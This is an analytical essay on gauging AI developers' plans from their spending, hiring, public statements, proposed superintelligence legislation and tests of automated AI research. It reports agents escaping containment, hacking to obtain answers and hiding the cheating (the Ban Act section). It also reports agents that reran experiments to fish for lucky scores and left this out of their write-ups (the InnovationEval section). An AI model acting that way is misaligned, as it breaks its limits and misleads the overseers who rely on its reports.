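The best public estimates of how AI developers divide their computing come from Epoch AI. Its estimate for OpenAI in 2024 started with figures that the company showed investors that September and that journalists then reported. They listed $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for *inference* (the computing that serves customers), and $1 billion for research computing, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, which brought total research and development, including training, to $5 billion. The investor figures included a forecast for the last quarter, and they probably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

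Epoch AI made similar estimates for Anthropic from press reports, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from documents they published before going public. The last column is derived from Epoch's figures.

| Developer and period | Research computing | Serving customers | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
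| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

All four spent more on research computing than on serving customers. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in those six months, and so few customers to serve, so its very high share doesn't mean it was closest to superintelligence. A falling share could be equally misleading. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $4 billion on serving its users between August and December 2025, more than twice what it spent in all of 2024. Its spending on research computing was also growing, to a projected $9 billion for 2025 (Epoch AI).

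Most research computing leaves no public trace. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training of released models took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing, 12 per cent of Z.ai's and 23 per cent of MiniMax's. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. An outsider who judges a laboratory's effort by the models it releases sees only a small part of it. The hidden part could include work towards an end state, but all three companies had a hidden part despite their different aims, so its existence is not a sign of anything unusual.

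OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19 billion went to research and development, according to a Chinese financial news report, 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, put the year's loss at about $38.5 billion. The loss exceeds the spending because, according to the Chinese report, about $30 billion of it came from revaluing investors' stakes before the company changed its legal structure. As with the CIA's revision, a huge change in the total mostly reflected a change in how accountants valued things.

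### Why capital spending is a poor guide

Much larger sums go into data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI capital projects in 2026, and several have since raised their planned spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put first-quarter spending at $156.1 billion, about $1 billion more than Epoch had predicted in February. Aggregate capital spending is evidently quite easy to forecast a few months ahead.

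Spending is less useful for finding out what a laboratory is researching. Some of the money pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI found that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI computing, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's share is growing. The company that owns a data centre may not be the one using it. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget (Epoch AI). In 2024 OpenAI rented nearly all its computing, so its capital spending would have revealed almost nothing about its research.

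At most other large companies, capital spending has little to do with AI. Yu and colleagues compared AI use with capital spending at 510 companies that had been in the S&P 500 at some time between 2016 and 2025. In 2025, 21 per cent of the companies were using AI in production or had made it central to their business. But companies rated higher for AI use did not consistently spend a larger share of their revenue on buildings and equipment, whether or not they were technology companies. Yu and colleagues suggest that most companies rent AI from a cloud provider. The well-known surge in spending involved fewer than six companies over two years.

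### What leading developers advertise for

For *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), Denain and Hutcheson collected the job openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Sales and related work, such as helping customers install AI, made up 31 per cent of Anthropic's openings, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, and 28 per cent of OpenAI's, up from 18 per cent. Research made up 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

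More than half of OpenAI's spending in 2025 was on research and development, although its job advertisements alone would suggest a sales company with a small laboratory. Both can be accurate, because research needs far more computing and fewer people than sales does. Research's share of openings can also fall when a company hires more salespeople, even if it recruits as many researchers as before. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a separate count, also found few research advertisements at OpenAI, possibly because companies often find leading researchers through personal contacts.

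Job advertisements are more useful for revealing that a project exists. OpenAI advertised 15 jobs working on a consumer device, and the descriptions mentioned a camera, a battery and a custom chip. DeepMind's advertisements suggested that it was building a humanoid robot. Anthropic was recruiting people to build simulated settings in which AI agents could practise long tasks. Such training might help automate AI research, but customers also want coding agents that can work for hours without help.

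Denain and Hutcheson warn that they could see open positions but not existing staff. A team with 20 openings may be large or may not exist yet, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. The same limits apply to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), which covers six developers. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek was recruiting for a data centre in Inner Mongolia and that ByteDance wanted engineers who knew Chinese-made chips as well as Nvidia's. But they could not tell how much computing power either company had, or how close China was to replacing American chips.

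An alarming job title can have a harmless explanation. *5 years of experience required* (Cyber Daily, March 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for experts on chemical weapons. Anthropic wanted someone to decide how its AI systems should handle information about such weapons and powerful explosives. It told Axios, for *Help wanted* (2026), that it hires people who understand such harms to test its models and strengthen their safeguards. This is plausible, because a company that sells chatbots to the public clearly needs such staff. But biodefence agencies have explained their own work in similar terms, and an outsider could not test Anthropic's explanation from the advertisement alone.

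### Gaming, shared causes and delay

To see how easily companies could manipulate these traces, Wen and Guo tried three tricks on their system: adding irrelevant diagrams, filing worthless AI patents and advertising AI jobs that nobody meant to fill. The diagrams did not help much. The other two tricks are more expensive because the system also checks whether later patents cite a company's patents and whether its job advertisements ask for skills that match its claims. However, the tricks were only simulated, and Wen and Guo accept that a determined company with enough resources could eventually adapt, so they withheld the system's exact thresholds.

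Job advertisements can be misleading without being part of a scheme. Bernard's *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real* describes employers that advertised positions they were not filling during a wave of layoffs. An analyst who counted those openings would have inferred growth at companies that were cutting costs.

Several traces may also have the same cause. A developer that raises a large sum from investors may then order more computing, advertise more jobs and sign more leases within a few months. Sources can overlap too. The reports by Stan, Zitron and 财联社 all concern the same OpenAI accounts, so their agreement on $34 billion counts as one observation. Most of the estimates of developers' computing and hiring come from Epoch AI, so an error in its assumptions could affect many of them.

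Job advertisements may become a worse guide to research as AI does more of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling roughly every month. A laboratory could expand its research by using more agents, without advertising any jobs. Computing's share of the research budget might then rise, although larger experiments would also raise it.

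The delay between spending and results varies too. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, and the public first saw it in early 2025. New staff can take longer to have an effect, and profit margins may fall before they rise. Among the technology companies that Yu and colleagues studied, average profit margins were 14.4 per cent for those with no evident use of AI, 12.4 per cent for those that had put it into particular products, and 17.4 per cent for those that had made it central. If companies pass through these stages in turn, an analyst who checked too early could conclude that the investment had failed.

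Contracts can reveal plans much earlier. By November 2026 Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. These show that the company expects to need a great deal of computing, but not what it will use it for in 2035. Plans can also change long before then. OpenAI's heavy spending on its video generator, Sora, correctly indicated what it was building but would have misled a forecaster about where the company was heading. OpenAI shelved Sora and other expensive side projects after its chief executive told staff to concentrate on the chatbot.

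## AI developers' statements compared with what they built

Companies, like governments, can change their aims, so an outsider judging a company's statements has to put them in date order and compare each with what the company was building at the time. Public records allow this comparison for OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI expressed restraint in an interview remark, Microsoft in a contract term, Google in a written pledge, and Anthropic in a stated preference.

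### OpenAI and superintelligence

"Our mission is to build AGI," Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, told the Financial Times in a May 2024 interview excerpted by OODA Loop. "I would not say our mission is to build superintelligence." By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, she meant a system that could do the cognitive tasks a human can do today, and by superintelligence, one "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than people.

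Her chief executive, Sam Altman, had given a different impression the previous November, when he told the same newspaper that he spent half his time researching "how to build superintelligence". A spokesperson reconciled the two statements by saying that OpenAI studied superintelligence as part of its AGI mission, according to Capelouto (2024), in *OpenAI forms safety council*. That is possible, since a company can research something without making it the goal.

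OpenAI's activities that month did not show whether it had lost interest in superintelligence. It announced that it had begun training a new model to reach the "next level of capabilities on our path to AGI", but a more capable model would also be a step towards superintelligence. It also dissolved its Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 to learn how to control superintelligent systems and promised a fifth of the company's computing power. A company that had lost interest in superintelligence would not need such a team. But Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025*, reports that senior staff left because they thought safety had come second to "shiny products", which suggests that OpenAI was in a hurry.

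In December 2024 Altman predicted a "long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence", according to TIME. A month later, in the blog post *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that", towards "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He attributed the shift to OpenAI's progress on its first goal and to what superintelligence could do for science and prosperity. He also wrote that "our vision won't change" and that only the tactics would. Jackson described superintelligence as OpenAI's primary focus for the coming year, which is a stronger claim than Altman made.

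Makanju's denial was a poor guide to what OpenAI would say eight months later, while Altman's 2023 remark was a good one. A reader who knew of both statements in May 2024 had some reason to trust Altman's more. He ran the company, while Makanju dealt with governments at a time when, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI was trying to reassure policymakers. But Altman had a motive to exaggerate, because ambitious goals attract investors and researchers.

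The difference between the two statements also depends on definitions. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is more than Makanju described, and some people would already call it superintelligence. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI also changed its mission statement six times in nine annual tax filings, eventually removing every reference to safety. OpenAI has described a change to its mission as rephrasing. By 2026, Altman was writing in a new set of principles about whether a few companies or people in general should control superintelligence (Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*).

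### Microsoft under a cap

Until 2025, Microsoft's partnership contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI by itself. The contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this "a big limitation" for a company of its size. The partners reportedly defined AGI as AI that could generate at least $100 billion in profits (BGR), a definition that would be hard to use to recognise AGI in a laboratory. The cap was much clearer, because engineers can count the operations in a training run.

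Microsoft built up staff, chips and models under the cap. Suleyman arrived in March 2024 with Karén Simonyan and other researchers from Inflection, the start-up he had co-founded. Microsoft then recruited from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and invested heavily in AI chips. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* reports that it also built smaller language models and image and voice systems. In August 2025 Microsoft released a preview of MAI-1, a language model it said it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia chips. Suleyman described the work as an effort at "self-sufficiency".

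Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025 that let Microsoft pursue AGI independently. Nine days later, Suleyman announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", with Simonyan as chief scientist. A new cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips was already running. Anyone who had followed the recruitment and chip purchases would not have been surprised. But Microsoft still had to learn to use its staff and chips for the largest models, and Suleyman told Axios that the team was still "a good year or two" from producing models at the frontier, the most advanced level of AI.

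A company that depends on one supplier has an ordinary commercial reason to build an alternative, so Microsoft's doing so does not mean it had secretly planned to compete all along. In *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, the interviewer recalled evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the original idea was for OpenAI to provide the models and Microsoft to build the products. This supports the view that the plan really changed. Suleyman called the change the next stage in a relationship that had evolved.

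Microsoft combined its new aim with a new form of restraint. Suleyman (2025) wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that the company would build systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with "real restrictions on autonomy", and would not build superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits". He told Semafor that accelerating regardless would be a "crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

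Yet Suleyman also told Axios that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". In his essay, he gives continuous self-improvement as a reason superintelligence would need constant containment. Microsoft was therefore openly working on something that the kind of superintelligence it rejected would probably need. Whether it keeps its word will depend partly on how it defines "humanist".

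### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018, and the company decided not to renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. He wrote that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies mainly intended to injure people, but would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

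The pledge seems to have led Google to give up potential business at first. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

In 2021, Google and Amazon won a cloud contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. Google said the contract was not aimed at military work related to weapons. In December 2022, Google and three other companies won a shared Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Cloud computing is dual-use, because the same service can run a payroll or help to choose targets. Google's AI principles restricted what it designed and deployed, so it could sell general-purpose computing to an army and still say that it was not building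 AI for weapons.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. Google kept a general commitment to human oversight and international law. Five months later, the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each.

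The cloud contracts were a sign that Google wanted defence customers, but they were weak evidence that it would drop the pledge, since the pledge had always allowed such work. Removing the pledge meant that employees and journalists could no longer hold Google to a written rule, but it did not show that the company was building a weapon.

### Anthropic and the frontier

In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on improving AI's capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. This was weaker than the promise not to advance the frontier of AI that people sometimes remember it making. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude once competitors' public models had narrowed the gap. Anthropic also argued in the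 essay that some safety research required the most advanced models, which implied that it would keep building them.

A month later, TechCrunch reported on documents Anthropic had prepared for investors. In them, Anthropic described plans for a model ten times as capable as the most powerful one then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own figures beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most common tests. Some outsiders complained because they thought Anthropic's leaders had privately promised not to do this, but the essay contains no such promise.

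Anthropic now reports that it is speeding up its own research. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the company said in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic still gives much the same reason for working at the frontier, which is that others would build these systems anyway and a company that cares about safety can do more by being among the leaders.

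Given that argument, a company's wish not to speed up progress is almost useless for forecasting, because the company can hold it sincerely and still release a stronger model whenever its rivals do. The investor documents were better evidence because they described how Anthropic intended to spend the money it was seeking. They were also a sales pitch, so a careful analyst would have discounted the numbers.

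### Hidden plans and changed minds

If the four companies had used their public statements to hide their plans, their internal documents should contradict those statements. Few such documents have become public. Anthropic's investor documents come closest, but the essay had already suggested that the company would build larger models. Company archives are mostly closed, so the scarcity of contradictory documents is only weak evidence that the companies had nothing to hide.

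A company that changes its mind openly should announce the change and give a reason that outsiders can check. Microsoft fits this description best, because its contract changed before its stated aim did. Google also announced its change, but the reason it gave, competition for AI leadership, could justify dropping almost any pledge, and that competition already existed in 2018. OpenAI fits worst, because Altman had described the later aim before Makanju denied it. The simplest explanation is that the two executives were speaking to different audiences, and that OpenAI's direction changed less than its statements did.

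Competition is another possible explanation, and it requires neither deceit nor a change of mind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe AI companies as stuck in a collective action problem. Each may prefer that nobody build superintelligence yet, but none can prevent it by stopping alone. They cite Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. This would explain why the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight while building more capable systems. But the argument also suits a company that wants to carry on, so outsiders cannot tell from the argument alone whether its leaders mean it.

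These four cases are well known because the companies' positions changed or seemed to change, so they cannot show how often companies abandon restraint.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Some legislators think companies' promises are the wrong basis for policy. Representative Greg Casar said that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). On 23 September 2026, he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would restrict some components of superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,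 2026).

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, the AGI that Makanju called OpenAI's mission would have been illegal. The bill's later wording might still cover AGI as OpenAI defines it. The summary also included any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. A rule like that would prevent a company from stopping just short of that level, as a threshold state can under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

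The bill restricts components by first defining a *superintelligence precursor characteristic* as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including systems that a company uses only internally.

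Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that current systems already meet the bill's criteria. The magazine is libertarian and hostile to the bill, but it relies on the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Sanders had also pointed to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide their cheating (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). If this counts as hacking and deception, the agents would meet two of the criteria. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports about their research suggest that their systems would also meet the first criterion.

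If every leading developer's systems have the traits, the list would be almost no evidence of any one company's aims. But a ban, unlike a forecast, does not require knowing those aims if AI that automates AI research is dangerous whoever builds it. The sponsors could also reply that they mean to stop some of today's most advanced work.

That reply is harder to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A customer-service chatbot that sometimes misleads people could count as able to deceive, although nobody thinks it is a step towards superintelligence. The phrase "could lead to" sets almost no limit, and biologists have the same difficulty deciding which work on mirror molecules to stop. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Reason adds that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a developer who misjudged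 a vague boundary might face them too.

A narrower list might avoid some of this. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he hoped some Republicans would support. It would leave most chatbots alone and directly affect Microsoft, which has said it is pursuing recursive self-improvement. But the existing bill mentions the term only once and never defines it. Legislators would have to decide how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement, as Anthropic has tried to do with its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

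### An agreement to limit training and research

The Act also uses a measure that is easier to apply. It would pause development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose much lower limits in an international agreement led by the United States and China.

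| Operations used in training | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Outside the pause | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Outside the pause | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Outside the pause | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁵ | Paused, then allowed with a charter | Prohibited |

The agreement would also restrict ordinary systems. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would prohibit training either again from scratch. People could keep using existing models, whereas the Act would ban possession of any system with a precursor trait. Scher and colleagues would also exempt safe systems for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce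 a dangerous system, and they think limits that are too high would be far worse than limits that are too low.

To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. That is a small cluster by AI companies' standards, and the rule would also cover universities and businesses with no interest in superintelligence.

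A limit on computing would gradually lose its effect if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, two years of research would let a developer do with 10²⁴ operations what now takes nine times as many. After a little over four years, a model small enough to need no approval could match the largest that the agreement would allow today. Some advances come faster, and the Transformer design alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would make general AI systems more capable, although they accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

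A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Finding a new method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

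Disclosure rules could make some indicators more informative. A large cluster of chips is now weak evidence of a company's aims, but if the law required owners to declare such clusters, an undeclared one would be much harder to explain innocently. There would still be false alarms, for example when a company had lost track of old chips or misunderstood the rules.

Microsoft's contract is a small, imperfect precedent for a limit on training. The contract capped the size of its models, but Microsoft could still gather researchers and chips, and it announced its new team within days of the cap's removal. A country that left an agreement to limit training could be in a similar position. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that if AI chips still exist, a country might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them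 could extend the time needed to a decade or more, but it would also deprive people of the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspections, sanctions and, if those failed, stronger action.

They also concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. But they argue that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The weight of that risk depends on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it could arrive. A reader who thinks it is remote would see the agreement as accepting large, certain drawbacks to avoid a speculative danger.

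The agreement mainly controls training because it assumes governments will act before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be more intrusive. They wrote before Anthropic reported that AI was completing a quarter of the company's research work with little supervision. If that work is as important as the figure suggests, limits on new training may already be too narrow.

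## Tests of whether AI agents' separate skills add up to automated research

The share of research work that a company hands to AI is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. Anthropic reported a share of 26 per cent in August. If *AI agents*, systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, finished that much of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people had to check the agents' work, and larger if the agents tried things that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

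AI R&D automation is a good test case for judging whether an actor is accumulating the components of a capability it has renounced, because developers have a commercial reason to build those components. Customers pay for agents that write code, run experiments, use other software and work for hours without help. A single system with all these skills might replace the researchers who built it. Outsiders can also rent the components and test them, which they cannot do with a foreign government's centrifuges.

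Unlike the governments in the nuclear cases, the leading AI developers do not renounce this capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away. Companies instead deny, model by model, that they have achieved it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three models in that family reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model at that threshold would help every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Outsiders can partly check such a claim by testing the model, which makes it more credible than a claim they could not test.

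### The parts that already exist

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about which parts of AI research would be automated first. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, because AI was still weak in reasoning, novelty and reliability. Most predicted that an AI able to solve the existing engineering tests would significantly accelerate AI research.

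AI has since come close to solving SWE-Bench, one of the best-known engineering tests, which consists of real programming problems. In May 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 per cent on it. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, concluded that AI could now automate "a major component of AI R&D". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in its models looking capable, but his claim covers only one component of that work.

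Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Coding is mainly part of designing experiments. Epoch AI divided the research more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each task. It based the list on earlier literature and brainstorming and calls it a first attempt.

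Agents already on sale combine several of these skills. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 of them, including chat assistants with tools, browser agents and agents that automate office work, based on public information and correspondence with developers. The browser agents had the most autonomy, because users had few chances to intervene once a task had begun. Developers disclosed much less about testing than about features. They published no results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents and gave no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

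The index is good evidence that the components exist and that companies sell them together. It is weaker evidence about research, because it records what agents can use and are allowed to do, not how well they do it. It also leaves out agents that laboratories do not release, which are the most likely to be doing AI research.

### Fourteen ways to measure automation

Tests of a model do not show how a laboratory uses it, so in March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen measures of how far automation has gone, how fast AI is improving and whether people can still oversee the research. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily work and four from facts about the organisation, such as its budget. The table lists six, with the feasibility rating Chan and colleagues gave each.

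| Measure | What a change could indicate | Feasibility | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Agents could do more of the work | High | Real research has vaguer aims and takes longer |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | AI is helping in practice | High | The estimates are subjective |
| How researchers spend their time | People are moving from doing research to directing agents | Moderate | The company's priorities may have changed |
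| Number of researchers | The company needs fewer people | Moderate to high | Funding and the labour market also affect hiring |
| How a company divides its computing | More of it runs agents for the company's own use | Moderate to high | Companies may define the categories differently |
| Computing's share of research spending | AI is replacing labour | High | Prices and training runs also affect it |

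The last measure is a company's spending on research computing divided by all its research spending, including salaries. This share should rise as agents take over work from people. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research computing and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, a share of 75 per cent. If it spends another $2 billion on computing to run research agents, the share rises to 80 per cent. But the share would also reach 80 per cent if the company spent the $2 billion on a larger training run, or if the price of computing rose by a third.

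Chan and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by also looking at how the company uses its computing. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it could still be small. OpenAI added that measures of adoption do not by themselves measure research progress.

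The number of researchers is even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect a company to need fewer people once AI does most of the work, but before then each researcher may become more valuable, because people still do whatever the agents cannot. Hiring could therefore rise for most of the transition to automated research and fall only near the end.

Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that the companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Many of the measures would also show automation only after it had happened. Test scores can give earlier warning, but forecasting from them is imprecise.

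### Whether agents could rediscover a human invention

Epoch AI tried to test a whole research project instead of its parts. In its InnovationEval, agents had to invent a new method of *post-training*, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. Epoch measured their work against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. It chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It cut off their internet access, gave each 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and asked them to beat a strong existing method.

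*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that, on a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the improvement within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, and its reported gain came from random variation between training runs.

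Both agents overstated what they had achieved. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them. Anyone who relied on the write-ups would have concluded that the agents had succeeded. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check everything such agents produce, which reduces the time the agents save.

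Newer models came out before Epoch finished the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several experiments with poor results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original, which suggests that the models had trouble both finding a good idea and implementing it.

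The test covers only one invention, and it compares the agents with a successful paper. Human researchers also fail often, and another team with the same instructions and budget might not have found anything as good as SDPO. The agents' failure to invent a rival method is therefore fairly weak evidence that they are far behind an average researcher. Their failure to match SDPO when they already knew the method is stronger evidence.

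According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI said that Sol had needed only a brief prompt to choose the training settings and processors for refining Luna and to run the script. This work is much of the engineering in a post-training project, but in Epoch's test Sol could not find a post-training method worth using.

### Whether researchers accepted the agents' findings

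Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Those researchers were well placed to notice a superficial answer, but they may also have preferred their own approach, and different judges might have been more lenient. Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents fail, but the results do show that an agent can complete every practical step of a project and still not produce a finding that experts accept.

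*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about two case studies, explains why ordinary tests can fail to show whether agents' separate skills add up to automated research. Most of these tests use narrow tasks with easily verified results, which agents have become good at. But much of AI research also involves deciding what would count as a good result.

Newer models have the same difficulty with less ambitious work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch does not build leading models, so these tasks are only indirect evidence about research at the labs that do.

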